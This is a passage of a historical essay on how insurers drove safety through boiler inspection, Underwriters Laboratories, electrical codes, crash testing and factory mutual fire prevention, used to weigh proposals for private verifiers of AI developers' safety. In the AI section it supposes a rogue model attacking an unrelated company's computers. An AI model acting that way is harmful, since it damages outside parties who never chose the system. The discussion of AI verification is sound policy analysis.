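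These figures are good evidence that inspectors found defects owners had missed or ignored, but they do not show how many explosions the inspectors prevented. According to the magazine Farm Collector, about one boiler a day exploded in the United States just before 1911. Hartford alone was finding more than 16,000 dangerous defects a year at the time, so unless uninsured boilers were in far better condition than insured ones, very few of those defects would have caused an explosion within the year. Hartford found 14 percent more defects in 1915 than in 1906, but the increase could mean that boilers had deteriorated, that Hartford inspected more of them or that its inspectors had become more thorough.

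People have nevertheless drawn strong conclusions from such counts. By January 1888 Hartford had carried out 799,582 inspections and found 93,022 dangerous defects. A boiler maker's handbook, *Steam*, inferred from this that more than one in nine boilers in common use was in a dangerous condition. But Hartford inspected the same boilers repeatedly, could find several defects in one boiler, and did not inspect a random sample. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of state and provincial inspectors, made a similar mistake in *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997). It noted that inspectors record far more violations than accidents, and concluded that inspection prevents accidents. But violations would also far outnumber accidents if most violations were harmless.

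Hartford also counted boiler explosions, largely from newspaper reports, and included boilers it did not insure. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Woodworking mills had 47 of them, far more than any other group. Britain had 36 explosions that year, but the number of American boilers is unknown, so these figures don't show which country's boilers were more dangerous. Hartford counted 254 deaths in 1886 and 304 in 1889, so the national toll was not falling, although deaths per boiler may have fallen as the number of boilers grew.

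Hartford's published totals do not separate insured from uninsured boilers, so they cannot be used to measure what insurance achieved. That would take a comparison of explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers of similar age and use. Emmott gave Parliament a rough version of that comparison for Britain in 1900.

Railway locomotives provide a different test, because they had government inspection but little insurance. Fitch reported that locomotive boilers had an extremely bad accident record and that most were uninsured. In 1911 the U.S. Congress created a federal inspection service, with a chief inspector in Washington and an inspector for each of fifty districts. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, then required its approval for the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers. Fitch acknowledged a noticeable decrease in explosions after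 that, even though the paper was about the merits of boiler insurance.

He had only a year or two of figures, but later research supports him. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, used published and unpublished records to study the federal service from 1912 to 1940. He found that the service sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, partly by easing agency problems, the difficulty that owners and managers have in getting others to act in their interest. His statistical model for 1923 to 1932 also supports the view that inspection made locomotives safer, but suggests that the improvement was expensive. After 1932 progress stalled. Inspection could therefore work without an insurer if the inspectors had legal authority and a budget.

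### A crack that no inspector could see

At about eight in the morning on March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. About 400 people were at work, 200 of them in a wing that collapsed. Fire broke out within minutes. The factory had automatic sprinklers, and fire insurers had charged it a rather low rate, but the collapse broke the sprinkler pipes. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 117.

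Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since it was new in 1891. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in the company's own magazine, *The Locomotive*, describes the boiler's history. Hartford's inspector had examined the inside on December 28, 1904, found no defects and declared the boiler perfectly safe. As far as anyone could tell, the factory did not use it again until March 19, the day before it exploded. It had plenty of water, and nobody found evidence that the engineer had been careless.

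The probable cause was the way the builder had joined the plates. In a lap joint, one edge of the plate overlaps the other and rivets pass through both. A crack can start on the hidden surface where the two layers touch and spread through most of the metal along the seam. Until it breaks through, no steam leaks out and an inspector cannot see it from either side. Hartford had an interest in saying that its inspector could not have found the crack, but two state inspectors and three insurance inspectors told the inquest that no known test would reveal one. The district attorney found no evidence of a crime, but he held the inventor of the lap-joint boiler morally responsible.

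Insurers knew that lap joints could develop hidden cracks, and builders already had an alternative, the butt joint, in which the edges of the plate meet and a separate strap covers the seam. But an insurer that refused to cover lap-joint boilers would have lost customers to companies that still covered them, and it could do nothing about boilers whose owners bought no insurance. Repeated inspection was a good way to find corrosion, scale and jammed valves, but the remedy for hidden cracks was to change the design of new boilers, which required a rule that bound every builder.

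### From company specifications to a national code

Hartford had written design rules long before Brockton. HSB states in its history that these "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for building and maintaining boilers, but Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, dates them to 1888, when the company was already 22 years old. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them under another name in 1889. At this stage an insurer wrote the rules and manufacturers agreed to them, but no law required anyone to follow them.

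Before the Brockton disaster, Massachusetts already had state boiler inspectors and some equipment rules, such as a requirement for a plug that melts and releases the steam if the water runs low. After the disaster, the state created a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional association. *140 Years and Counting* attributes the Massachusetts law to the shock of the disaster and does not mention a campaign by insurers.

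In Ohio, the engineers who operated steam plants had been asking for compulsory inspection for years. Two bills had failed in the legislative session before three boilers exploded at a sheet-metal mill in Canton in May 1910, killing at least 15 people. Farm Collector names two boiler-industry men as the most influential sponsors of the law that followed in 1911: W. C. Connelly, a boiler builder, and Isaac Harter Jr., who had run a manufacturer's boiler department. Ohio also had reason to act because dealers were reportedly selling old boilers there that Indiana and other states had banned, after repainting them and coating them with tar. A law in one state could push banned boilers into another, much as British insurers had pushed the boilers they rejected into the second-hand market.

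The Ohio law required a yearly inspection of boilers, inside and out, and set up a board to make rules for their construction. From July 1912 the board's rules banned new lap-joint boilers, which insurers had not achieved through inspection. But the law exempted locomotives and many portable boilers, including those that farmers used.

Manufacturers now faced a different set of rules in each state that passed a law. Brennan quotes C. E. Gorton, the chairman of a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps to satisfy every state standard. Gorton said the builder would have had to extend the boiler to fit two more. A national code would let manufacturers sell one design everywhere.

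Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association, proposed such a code in 1911, when he was president of ASME. John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. Its other members included two professors, a steel producer, two more boiler manufacturers and one insurance engineer. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprints the finished code and names its 17 advisers. One represented boiler insurance, and the others included railway engineers and makers of heating boilers and threshing machines.

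The committee delivered the code in February 1915. It said its main aim was safe boilers, but that it had also tried to spare users and manufacturers undue hardship by not "departing too widely from present practice". The code set requirements for materials, construction and working pressure, and the committee asked for a permanent body to revise them as engineering advanced. Hartford's specifications may well have influenced the text through the manufacturers' association, but Stevens also brought his experience of the Massachusetts rules. Insurers helped to write the code, but engineers and manufacturers held most of the committee's seats.

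### Insurers' inspectors and the power of the state

A private society could not force anyone to follow its code. The California commission's 1916 draft shows how a state could do that with the inspectors insurers already employed. Committees of boiler makers, users, unions, city officials and insurers wrote the orders, and three of the 19 members came from insurance companies, two of them from Hartford. The draft made the ASME code part of the state's rules, with some changes for existing boilers. Every boiler it covered would need an inspection inside and out each year, but the state would not inspect a boiler that an insurer already inspected, on these conditions:

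- The insurer's own rules had to agree with the state's.
- Its inspectors had to pass a state examination and hold a certificate, which the state could revoke.
- It had to use the state's forms and send in a copy of each annual report within 21 days.
- If it refused, cancelled or discontinued insurance on a boiler, it had to tell the state immediately where the boiler was and why.

In California, an insurer's rejection of a boiler would alert an agency with the power to enforce safety orders, whereas owners in Britain had been able to keep using boilers that an insurer had rejected. The draft also required the owner to display a certificate stating the highest permitted pressure, and prohibited operating the boiler above it. A new boiler without the ASME stamp would need a larger margin of safety and a joint inspection by the state and another certified inspector.

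Under this arrangement, the state did not have to hire enough inspectors for every factory, and insurers gained customers who needed an inspection anyway. Unlike the British bill of 1869, which insurers had opposed, the American system gave much of the inspecting to insurers, and they came to support it. Their inspectors now answered to the state as well as to their employers.

Inspectors still had to satisfy separate authorities in each state. In 1919 state boiler officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to promote "one code, one inspector, and one stamp", the phrase Brennan uses as his title. The board registered boilers and commissioned inspectors whose qualifications other states could accept. By 1924 manufacturers had put its stamp on 20,000 boilers, and 338 inspectors held its commissions.

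Insurers still do most of the inspections that American boiler laws require. Their share was about 80 percent in 2005, according to Claims Journal's *S.C. Legislature Gives Final Approval to Boiler Safety Legislation* (2005). Alaska has an arrangement much like the Californian draft, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' guide to boiler laws, *NB-370, National Board Synopsis*. The state accepts an insurer's inspection in place of its own, and the insurer must notify the state when it suspends cover because a boiler is dangerous. Some states also give insurers a formal role in making the rules. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10* gives them one of the four associate seats on the Board of Boiler Rules, alongside users, manufacturers and an operating engineer.

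### Ninety years of adoption

The code spread slowly. Alaska passed its boiler law in 1955 and Alabama in 2000, according to the National Board. Alabama's law exempts some insured equipment, including any electricity-generating boiler that a state-certified inspector examines regularly.

In April 2005, 90 years after ASME published its code, South Carolina and Wyoming were the only states without a boiler law. An explosion had recently killed someone at a plant in Columbia, South Carolina, and the American Insurance Association was urging the state's legislators to pass a bill based on the National Board's model, Claims Journal reported. The insurers argued that a law would get every hazardous boiler registered and let the state shut down dangerous ones. Insurers could not shut down a boiler themselves, even one they inspected. They also stood to gain business, since inspections are easier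 to sell when the law requires them.

South Carolina's boiler bill became law on May 18, 2005, without the governor's signature. It required new boilers to meet the ASME code or another nationally recognized one, and to be registered with the National Board. It provided no money for state deputy inspectors, so the programme had to rely on inspectors from insurance companies. Wyoming was then the only state without a boiler law. Its entry in the National Board's *National Board Synopsis of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Laws, Rules and Regulations* (2024) still lists ASME stamps for pressure vessels but not for boilers.

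## Underwriters Laboratories and insurer-funded testing

In the 1890s fire insurers began paying for a laboratory that tested products before anyone installed them. A boiler insurer could send someone to look at every boiler it covered, but fire insurers could not check all the electrical equipment in a building, which might contain hundreds of switches, sockets and lengths of wire, many inside the walls. An inspector could see whether a contractor had installed a wire properly, but not whether its rubber insulation was sound.

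### The wiring at the World's Fair

By 1881 one insurer had reported 23 fires caused by the new electric lighting in 65 New England textile mills, according to *NEC History*. In 1892 the companies due to insure the 1893 Chicago World's Fair considered refusing to cover it. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, attributes their reluctance to the miles of wire that builders had run through a city of temporary buildings faced with jute and plaster. The Palace of Electricity worried insurers most, because it put untried equipment beside material that burned easily.

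The insurers had no claims history for an electrical system of this size, so they needed someone to assess it by inspection. Two Chicago insurance associations asked colleagues in Boston for help and hired William Merrill, a young electrical engineer and inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. He reviewed the wiring, exhibits and fire alarms, and the insurers agreed to cover the fair partly because of his inspections. The fair had some electrical fires but no major ones, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

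Merrill had already proposed a testing laboratory to the Boston Board, which turned him down. In Chicago, local insurers and some equipment manufacturers backed the idea, and in 1894 he opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau in a room above a fire insurance patrol's horses. The equipment and furniture cost about $350, according to Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), whose copyright the laboratory held. Merrill's first report, in March 1894, covered an asbestos paper that was supposed to be fireproof and non-absorbent. He found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture, which made it unsuitable as electrical insulation.

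In 1895 the laboratory carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. No insurer would have spent that much to check the switches in one house, but a test of one switch design was useful to every insurer that covered a building containing the switch.

### From written standard to label

The laboratory took the name Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 and began issuing labels in 1906. By the early 1920s, a product had to go through a fixed series of steps to earn a label.

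The laboratory first needed a written standard for that type of product. It worked out its standards with manufacturers, and each standard set a minimum that companies could exceed. For example, the metal armour on one common type of electrical cable had to withstand a pull of 150 pounds for one minute without opening. The standard also specified the apparatus and procedure, so that rival manufacturers faced the same test.

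The manufacturer then sent in samples. Engineers tried to reproduce careless use as well as normal use. They turned one batch of switches on and off 6,000 times. They tied down the pedal of a hot-air hand dryer to find out whether the dryer would start a fire if somebody left a bucket on the pedal. Underwriters Laboratories reports that in 1916 the average test took a month and about half of all products failed. A manufacturer could often fix a small fault and try again.

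A council of experts, many of them from insurance companies, reviewed the engineers' findings. If the council agreed that the product met the standard, the laboratory added it to a published list.

Merrill told a fire-protection conference in 1914 that even the most careful test of a sample could not guarantee the quality of everything a factory made afterwards (speech reprinted in Schulte 2012, *Fire Protection History-Part 91*). By then the laboratory did 60 percent of its work off-site, and its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories. Before a company received its first labels, an engineer checked that the factory could make the product properly, and the local inspector received a handbook listing every check to make. Inspectors then returned regularly, sometimes without warning. The company could not change the design, even to improve it, without consulting the laboratory.

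Brearley describes a manufacturer with labelled products at twelve plants who thought the inspections were superfluous because his own requirements were stricter than the laboratory's. The laboratory's inspectors found that some plants were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors were rejecting defective products. He needed three years to fix everything.

In industries with many manufacturers, the laboratory gave each company demerits for samples that failed its tests. A roofing company received 30 demerits if 5 percent of its samples failed a certain test, but 48 if 7 percent failed, because the penalty rose faster above 6 percent. If a company had too many demerits, the laboratory told it by telegram to stop using the label until the laboratory had investigated. Each company also saw its rivals' scores, with code letters in place of their names.

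In 1922 the laboratory issued more than 500 million labels and had about 250 inspectors, which works out to about two million labels per inspector. For most products, the label meant that the design had passed and that somebody was checking the factory. The laboratory can't have tested each item of those products, although its inspectors did test every section of fire hose.

The label had no legal backing at first, but it mattered because people looked for it. Insurers considered it when judging a building's risk, and city electrical inspectors relied on it because they could not test rubber insulation on site. Contractors therefore bought labelled goods to pass inspection, and dealers stocked what contractors would buy. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, a case of electrical receptacles sold for $10 a hundred after the auctioneer said they were approved. The buyer found that they were not on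 the laboratory's list, and when they were auctioned again the best offer was $4. The label usually cost less than 1 percent of the product's price.

### The National Electrical Code

A good switch can still start a fire if an electrician connects it badly, so insurers also wanted rules for installation. They published a national wiring code in March 1893, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*, but the electric light companies had a different one. By 1895 American electricians faced five conflicting codes.

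In March 1896, 23 people met in New York to agree on a single electrical code. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* lists General Electric, Westinghouse, telegraph companies, street railways, architects and fire chiefs among those represented. The proceedings, *National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules*, record that Merrill attended as the delegate of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the fire insurers' trade association. The Board issued the resulting National Electrical Code of 1897 as its own rules. The 1899 edition, *National Electric Code*, names nine associations that had approved it, including the national societies of architects, electrical engineers and mechanical engineers.

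Merrill brought his experience of testing to the conference, but his laboratory was only two years old and could have tested only a small part of what the code covered. The laboratory probably mattered more after the conference. The code set requirements for both materials and wiring, and a contractor or inspector could check the materials by looking for the laboratory's label. Laboratory staff also helped to revise the rules. Dana Pierce, who ran the New York laboratory, chaired the 31-member committee responsible for the 1920 edition, according to NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019). His colleague Alvah Small later chaired the committee, according to Electrical Contractor's *Origin Story*.

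Insurers did more to start this code than to start the national boiler code. But in both cases, the industry helped write rules it would have to follow, which cities and states could then use in their own laws.

### Were there fewer electrical fires?

None of these histories gives a measured effect on electrical fires. Brearley wrote that the laboratory saved thousands of lives a year but gave no calculation. He also noted that people had almost stopped blaming fires of unknown origin on "defective insulation". Wire had probably improved, but investigators may also have changed what they wrote when they did not know the cause.

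Total fire losses remained very high. Small said in 1922 that fires had destroyed nearly $500 million of property in the United States the year before, which he called "utterly disgraceful". These losses do not show that the laboratory failed, because the country was putting up more buildings and using far more electricity, and many fires had nothing to do with wiring.

A more recent claim has the same problem. In *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Crawford and Goh (2025) report that American home fires fell from over 750,000 in 1980 to just over 350,000 in 2023. They credit much of the fall to codes, materials and standards that grew out of the insurers' early work. But their comparison starts 86 years after Merrill opened his laboratory and includes fires of every kind. A proper test would compare similar buildings with and without labelled equipment,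 or cities that began to require it at different times.

There is better evidence that testing changed the products. In the laboratory's early years, Merrill and a colleague criticised several standard makes of fire sprinkler and worried that experts in the East would attack their report. Instead, the manufacturers came to see the pair and began making improvements.

The tests could also miss dangers that did not involve fire. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that it and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos slows fire, but inhaling its fibres can kill. Fire insurers paid for burnt buildings, not lung disease, so they had no financial reason to look for this hazard, even if the methods of the time could have found it.

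### From subsidies to fees

Local insurers supported the laboratory at first, and the National Board soon added a small allowance. In 1903 the Board made a larger grant, which helped pay for a fireproof building in Chicago. But manufacturers took on the running costs earlier than the usual account suggests. The laboratory's 1901 charter already allowed it to sign contracts with them. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints a 1912 speech in which the Board's president, George Babb, described the arrangement. He said the insurers had paid for the buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends. Manufacturers paid the operating cost of testing and labelling their own products, as nearly as the laboratory could calculate it.

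In 1917 the laboratory separated its finances from the Board's and supported itself with fees. Disputes with manufacturers, including a lawsuit, seem to have been one reason. The laboratory had argued with makers of rubber-covered wire for five years before they agreed on how to improve the wire's quality. In December 1911 a fire-hose manufacturer had sued the Board, alleging that it had damaged the company's business and was a monopoly in restraint of trade. An official of the Board later wrote to Merrill that the Board needed to keep out of such disputes. Merrill also wanted more independence, and he objected to press notices saying that the Board made large annual contributions to the laboratory.

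A laboratory funded by manufacturers' fees has an obvious reason to be lenient with them. Underwriters Laboratories removed the most direct incentive by charging the same whether a product passed or failed. It also charged only its costs and had no shareholders. But it could sell labels only for products that had passed, and it sold hundreds of millions of them. Even a non-profit may want to grow, and driving customers away would have prevented that.

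The evidence that Underwriters Laboratories stayed strict comes mainly from its own histories. It failed about half of what it tested and suspended labels. When a grateful manufacturer gave four engineers a thousand-dollar watch each, Merrill made him take them back. These details are encouraging, but nobody outside the laboratory seems to have checked its verdicts systematically.

The insurers' continuing influence is a stronger reason to think that the testing was honest. A.G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired the laboratory's board from 1921 to 1938, well after the subsidies ended, and insurance experts still sat on the councils that reviewed its findings. If labelled products had started causing fires, insurers could have stopped giving weight to the label, making it worth much less to manufacturers. A manufacturer that failed the test could not easily turn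 to another laboratory, because inspectors were looking for that particular label. The hose maker complained about this kind of power, but it also meant the laboratory did not have to compete by being lenient.

### Would the same arrangement work for AI?

Weil discusses this history because his opponents cite it. Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and others want private verifiers to check AI developers' safety. Under the leading proposals, developers would choose and pay their verifiers. Supporters point to Underwriters Laboratories as a private certifier that people trust even though manufacturers pay it.

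Weil replies that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to underwriters, who lost money when buildings burned. He thinks manufacturers' fees do little harm today because a product's buyers are usually the people it might injure, so they want strict testing. In his view, AI is different because much of the harm would fall on outsiders. If a rogue model attacked an unrelated company's computers, for example, the developer and its customers might not suffer, so the customers would have little reason to insist on a strict verifier.

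Weil's account of the early laboratory is right about who controlled it but too simple about who paid. Manufacturers were covering the running costs by 1912, six years after the label was introduced and before most of its growth. The laboratory therefore built its reputation largely on fees from the companies it judged, which supports his opponents' case. But insurers had paid for the buildings, helped review the results and used them to decide what to cover. This supports Weil's case and suggests that the source of the fees matters less than whether someone with money at stake relies on the verdict and can reject it.

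Paying for fires was not enough to make insurers want better testing. The Boston Board's members paid for fires too, yet they rejected Merrill's laboratory. A New York legislative inquiry that began in 1910 described an older type of underwriter who "did not believe in preventing fires", because fires brought in business. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force*, a history of the National Board, quotes this passage and an insurance journal of 1880 that took much the same view. Such underwriters had nearly disappeared by the time of the inquiry, but insurers had paid for fires for generations before they took up prevention on this scale.

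Buyers of early electrical goods bore only part of the risk. Fires spread to neighbours, and tenants did not choose the wiring in their walls. In 1903 a stage light short-circuited at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago and set fire to a curtain, and 602 people died. Most buyers also could not tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Brearley observed that a householder would have to be an expert on rubber, wax, brass and porcelain to judge what a contractor had installed. Much of the demand for safe products came from insurers and city inspectors, who looked for the label on other people's behalf. Certification can therefore work even when outsiders bear much of the risk, provided somebody other than the buyer insists on it.

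Supporters of developer-paid verifiers would address the conflict of interest by having the government license the verifiers and revoke the licence of any that graded too generously, as some current bills provide. Weil objects that an agency could second-guess the verifiers only if it had the expertise they were brought in to supply.

Product testing suggests that this objection is serious but not decisive. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, now keeps a list of approved testing laboratories, of which Underwriters Laboratories is only one, according to doc.surf's *UL (safety organization)*. An agency could catch a lax laboratory without repeating all of its work. It could buy some labelled switches and retest them, much as Merrill's staff retested goods that had been in use for years. This would be harder for AI because a retest needs an agreed test. Engineers knew that poor insulation,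 overheating and stray sparks caused electrical fires, and they could reproduce all three on a bench. If experts do not agree on what a safe AI system must withstand, the agency has no good way to tell whether a verifier was too lenient or held a different opinion.

### The highway safety institute

Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. Crawford and Goh report that it was founded by three insurance associations whose members held 80 percent of the car insurance market, and insurers still fund it. Carmakers do not hire the institute to certify their cars, so it has less reason to please them than a laboratory that depends on their fees.

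The institute began by supporting other people's highway safety work and turned to scientific research in 1968. Its published ratings let buyers compare cars and give carmakers a reason to avoid a bad rating, whether or not a better one would lower anyone's premium. Insurers also use its research to judge risks. Some of its clearest successes came through the government. According to Crawford and Goh, its bumper tests in 1969 led to the first federal bumper standards, and its crash tests in 1973 led to federal rules on fuel systems, meant to reduce leaks and fires after rear-end collisions. In 1976 a congressional committee watched film of its crash tests, which showed how well airbags worked in frontal crashes.

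The institute also addresses harm to outsiders more directly than the electrical laboratory does. It rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who had no say in which car the driver bought. Weil's explanation is that nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay when their customers injure someone else. Insurers would have had less reason to fund the tests without that requirement, and carmakers could have ignored the findings on bumpers and fuel tanks if there had been no federal rules.

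## Factory mutuals and fire prevention in mills

Fire insurers in the 1890s paid for a laboratory because they could not check every wire themselves. Mill owners in New England had started a more thorough system nearly sixty years earlier, in which they became their own insurers and made rules for each mill's building, equipment and management.

In 1835 Zachariah Allen owned a woollen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, with fire doors and other unusual safeguards. Insurers were raising rates for all mill owners, regardless of their records, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*. Allen asked for a lower premium. His insurer refused, saying it knew nothing about his mill or apparatus, according to the encyclopedia article *Zachariah Allen*.

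Allen and other careful owners left to form the Manufacturers' Mutual Fire Insurance Company. It accepted only lower-risk mills with adequate protection and charged them less than other insurers would have, according to the biographical note *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. Allen's innovation was to choose members by how well they guarded against fire. The mutual form itself was older. Baranoff, a historian of fire insurance, dates the first American mutual to 1735, in Charleston, where a major fire put it out of business in 1741.

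One mutual could not survive the loss of a whole factory, so Allen formed a second in 1848 and helped start others. The first two companies each insured a mill for no more than $15,000, and the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, founded in 1850, for no more than $30,000. The owner of a large mill therefore bought policies from several companies, which later shared the cost of inspections.

### Deposits and returns

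*The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) describes the system in detail. Atkinson had been treasurer of several manufacturing companies before becoming president of the Boston company in 1878, and he was describing his own success.

Each member paid a deposit at the start of the policy year. The company used it to pay claims and expenses and returned the rest. In the early decades members also signed notes for five times the deposit, which the company could call in after a disastrous year. None of the associated companies had to call in these notes between 1850 and 1900, even though the Chicago and Boston fires of the early 1870s bankrupted many other insurers.

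In 1898 The Conservative, a Nebraska newspaper, printed Atkinson's totals for his company, apparently covering his first twenty years as president. The company had received about $15 million in premiums, paid about $2.5 million in losses, spent a little over $1 million on expenses and returned the other $11.5 million or so to policyholders. At the average rate, a mill with about $100,000 of cover paid a deposit of $900. About $150 of that paid for fires and $60 for expenses, and the owner got $690 back, so the insurance cost him $210. In the latest year the company returned 95 percent of premiums, which would have reduced the cost to $45.

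Some mills needed more cover than the mutuals could safely provide. For many years stock companies insured the excess at the same rate but returned none of the premium, so the owner paid the full $900 for each $100,000 of that cover. The stock companies kept the profit on mills that the mutuals' rules had helped make safer.

Returned premiums rewarded members as a group. The Boston company had 110 members in its first two years, so a typical owner who prevented a fire got back only about 1 percent of what the company saved. That was too little to persuade an owner to buy a pump, so the company needed other ways to enforce precautions. Atkinson replaced casual yearly visits by company officers with quarterly inspections. In his first two years, the company cancelled many policies on mills that it could not bring up to standard. It also refused to renew the policies of two or three members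 who had apparently tried to inflate a claim.

FM, the successor to the factory mutuals, still returns money to its members. It planned a record $1.5 billion credit in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *FM Planning Its Largest Membership Credit of $1.5 Billion on Loss Prevention* (2026). FM attributes this mainly to its clients' prevention work, though a year with few disasters would also leave more to return.

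### The small causes of large fires

Atkinson began by tabulating the causes of the company's past fires. Broken lanterns had caused many of them, and when he examined the lanterns in members' mills, he could not find a safe one. The company worked with a manufacturer for five years to develop a safe lantern at a moderate price. Afterward, Atkinson knew of no sizeable loss he could reasonably blame on a faulty lantern.

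Oil was another common cause of mill fires. Rags soaked in animal oil can heat up as the oil reacts with oxygen, until they catch fire without a spark. Mineral oil does not react this way, and the company's research showed that adding one-third mineral oil to lard oil removed the danger. But many mineral oils evaporated too easily. After a fire spread from loom to loom across a weaving room, Atkinson had the oil tested and found that it lost 24 percent of its weight or volume in ten hours at 140 degrees.

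He told the makers of such oils that he would warn every member not to buy them. They threatened to sue, and he urged them to go ahead because he wanted to publish the facts. They changed their methods instead. A year later, when he wanted some of the dangerous oil for an experiment, he could not find any on the market. Several members told him that they had saved more on lubricants in two years than they had spent on insurance.

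The companies also tested hose, pumps, fire doors and roof coverings. Iron fire doors had warped and let flames through, so the companies promoted wooden doors covered in tin. Their laboratory tested whether rats could start fires by gnawing matches. One rat ignored the matches for two weeks before setting some alight, and the next began at once. The companies gave their findings free to members, prospective members and architects.

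The factory mutuals offer better evidence than boiler inspection does that insurers can discover for themselves what makes an activity dangerous. Their claims records pointed to causes of fire that individual owners had missed, and engineers and chemists could reproduce those causes in a laboratory. But the insurers relied on outside scientists for some of the work, and they did not invent the automatic sprinkler, their most important safeguard.

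### Slow-burning mills and sprinklers

The factory mutuals aimed to make mills burn slowly rather than to make them fireproof. In what they called slow-burning or mill construction, builders used a few large timbers instead of many small ones, because a thick timber chars on the outside while its core stays strong. The handbook *Fire Prevention and Fire Protection* gives the example of an 8-inch pine pillar designed to carry five times its normal load. If a fire charred it more than an inch deep all round, less than half the wood would remain, but the pillar could still carry twice its normal load for a time. Bare steel or iron was less reliable in a fire.

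The handbook reprints the Boston company's 1908 standards. Under these standards, floors were solid planks at least 4 inches thick, with no holes for fire to pass through. Stairs and elevators were in brick towers with automatic fire doors, and solid brick walls separated the main driving belts from the workrooms. Cotton warehouses were divided into compartments of about 5,000 square feet, so that a fire would destroy only part of the stock. A modern mill could still burn badly. In 1907 a fire wrecked a five-storey brick mill in Dover, New Hampshire, according to the City of Dover's *Report on the Cocheco*.

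An automatic sprinkler opens when heat melts a piece of solder, so it can start fighting a fire before anyone arrives. By 1880 a few manufacturers had installed sprinklers on their own initiative. Some of Atkinson's fellow insurers were sceptical and two firmly opposed the idea, but he feared that larger, faster mills would ruin the mutuals without better protection. He told his colleagues they must make sprinklers a condition of insurance, whatever the cost. Installation was more than half complete within ten years and finished within twenty.

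Lower premiums alone would probably have taken longer to get sprinklers into mills. Sprinklers cost about 1 percent of a mill's value, or $1,000 for a $100,000 mill. Atkinson expected full protection to reduce losses from the fifty-year average of 16.5 cents a year per $100 insured to 10 cents, which would save that mill $65 a year and pay for the sprinklers in about 15 years. The benefit was larger than this, because the average already included some mills with sprinklers and a fire could also stop production for months. But an owner might still have put off the expense if the insurer had not required it. In Britain, the sprinkler promoter Parmelee courted insurers in 1881 and 1882 because he realised that mill owners would not spend the money without a reasonable return, according to Canutesoft's *History of fire sprinkler systems 1881-1888*.

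Sprinklers usually worked. *Yale Readings in Insurance* (Zartman 1909) includes a record of 8,942 fires in buildings with sprinklers. The sprinklers put out 5,791 of the fires unaided and were practically useless in only 483. Nearly half of the failures happened because someone had shut off the water or the equipment was defective or incomplete. Regular inspection could prevent many of those failures.

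The company also learned not to rely too heavily on its own claims history. Its largest loss, $225,000, was in a building used only for weaving. The company had not insisted on sprinklers there because no serious fire had ever started in a member's weaving department.

### Losses per $100 insured

Atkinson's history gives no losses by decade, but his totals allow a rough comparison of the years before and after he became president:

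| Property and period | Yearly fire loss per $100 insured |
|---|---|
| Boston company, 1850 to 1877 | about 25 cents |
| Boston company, 1878 to 1898 | about 15 cents |
| Boston company, fifty-year average | 16.5 cents |
| Boston company, year to mid-1898 | up to 1.4 cents |
| All insured American property, about 1899 | up to about 40 cents |

The figure for 1878 to 1898 is $2.5 million of losses divided by about $1.7 billion of insurance, the sum of the amounts insured each year. The figure for the period before 1878 is less certain because it comes from subtracting the 1878 to 1898 amounts from the fifty-year totals. The latest year's result was partly luck. About 130 of the company's 1,927 fires caused four-fifths of its losses, so a year without a large fire could look remarkably safe.

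The national figure is rougher because it assumes that insurers paid 60 percent of premiums in claims in 1899, as Atkinson says they did in 1882. It also covers houses, shops and warehouses, so it does not show what stock companies lost on similar mills, which neither Atkinson nor the other histories report. But insurers had once considered cotton mills especially dangerous. In about 1850 the president of a prosperous Boston insurer told Atkinson that his company would not insure a mill against fire at any price. By 1900 the factory mutuals were losing less on each $100 of mill insurance than insurers probably lost on the average American building.

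### Why were the losses so low?

Mutual ownership gave factory mutuals a stronger reason to prevent fires than stock insurers had. In *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes 2015), the sociologist Marc Schneiberg explains that many stock insurers did not mind high losses as long as they could raise premiums to match, which agreements among insurers and agents helped them do. If an insurer's profit is a fixed share of premiums, halving the number of fires may eventually halve its profit. A factory mutual returned the savings from fewer fires to its members.

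But ownership cannot be the whole explanation. When Atkinson took over in Boston, the oldest factory mutual had been running for 43 years, yet the companies still inspected haphazardly, paid little attention to automatic sprinklers and had no tables showing which kinds of mill were most dangerous. Losses fell after those practices changed, while the ownership stayed the same. Some stock insurers also took prevention seriously. Atkinson praised the recent work of stock fire insurers in Boston, and Hartford Steam Boiler, also a stock company, had inspected boilers carefully since the 1860s.

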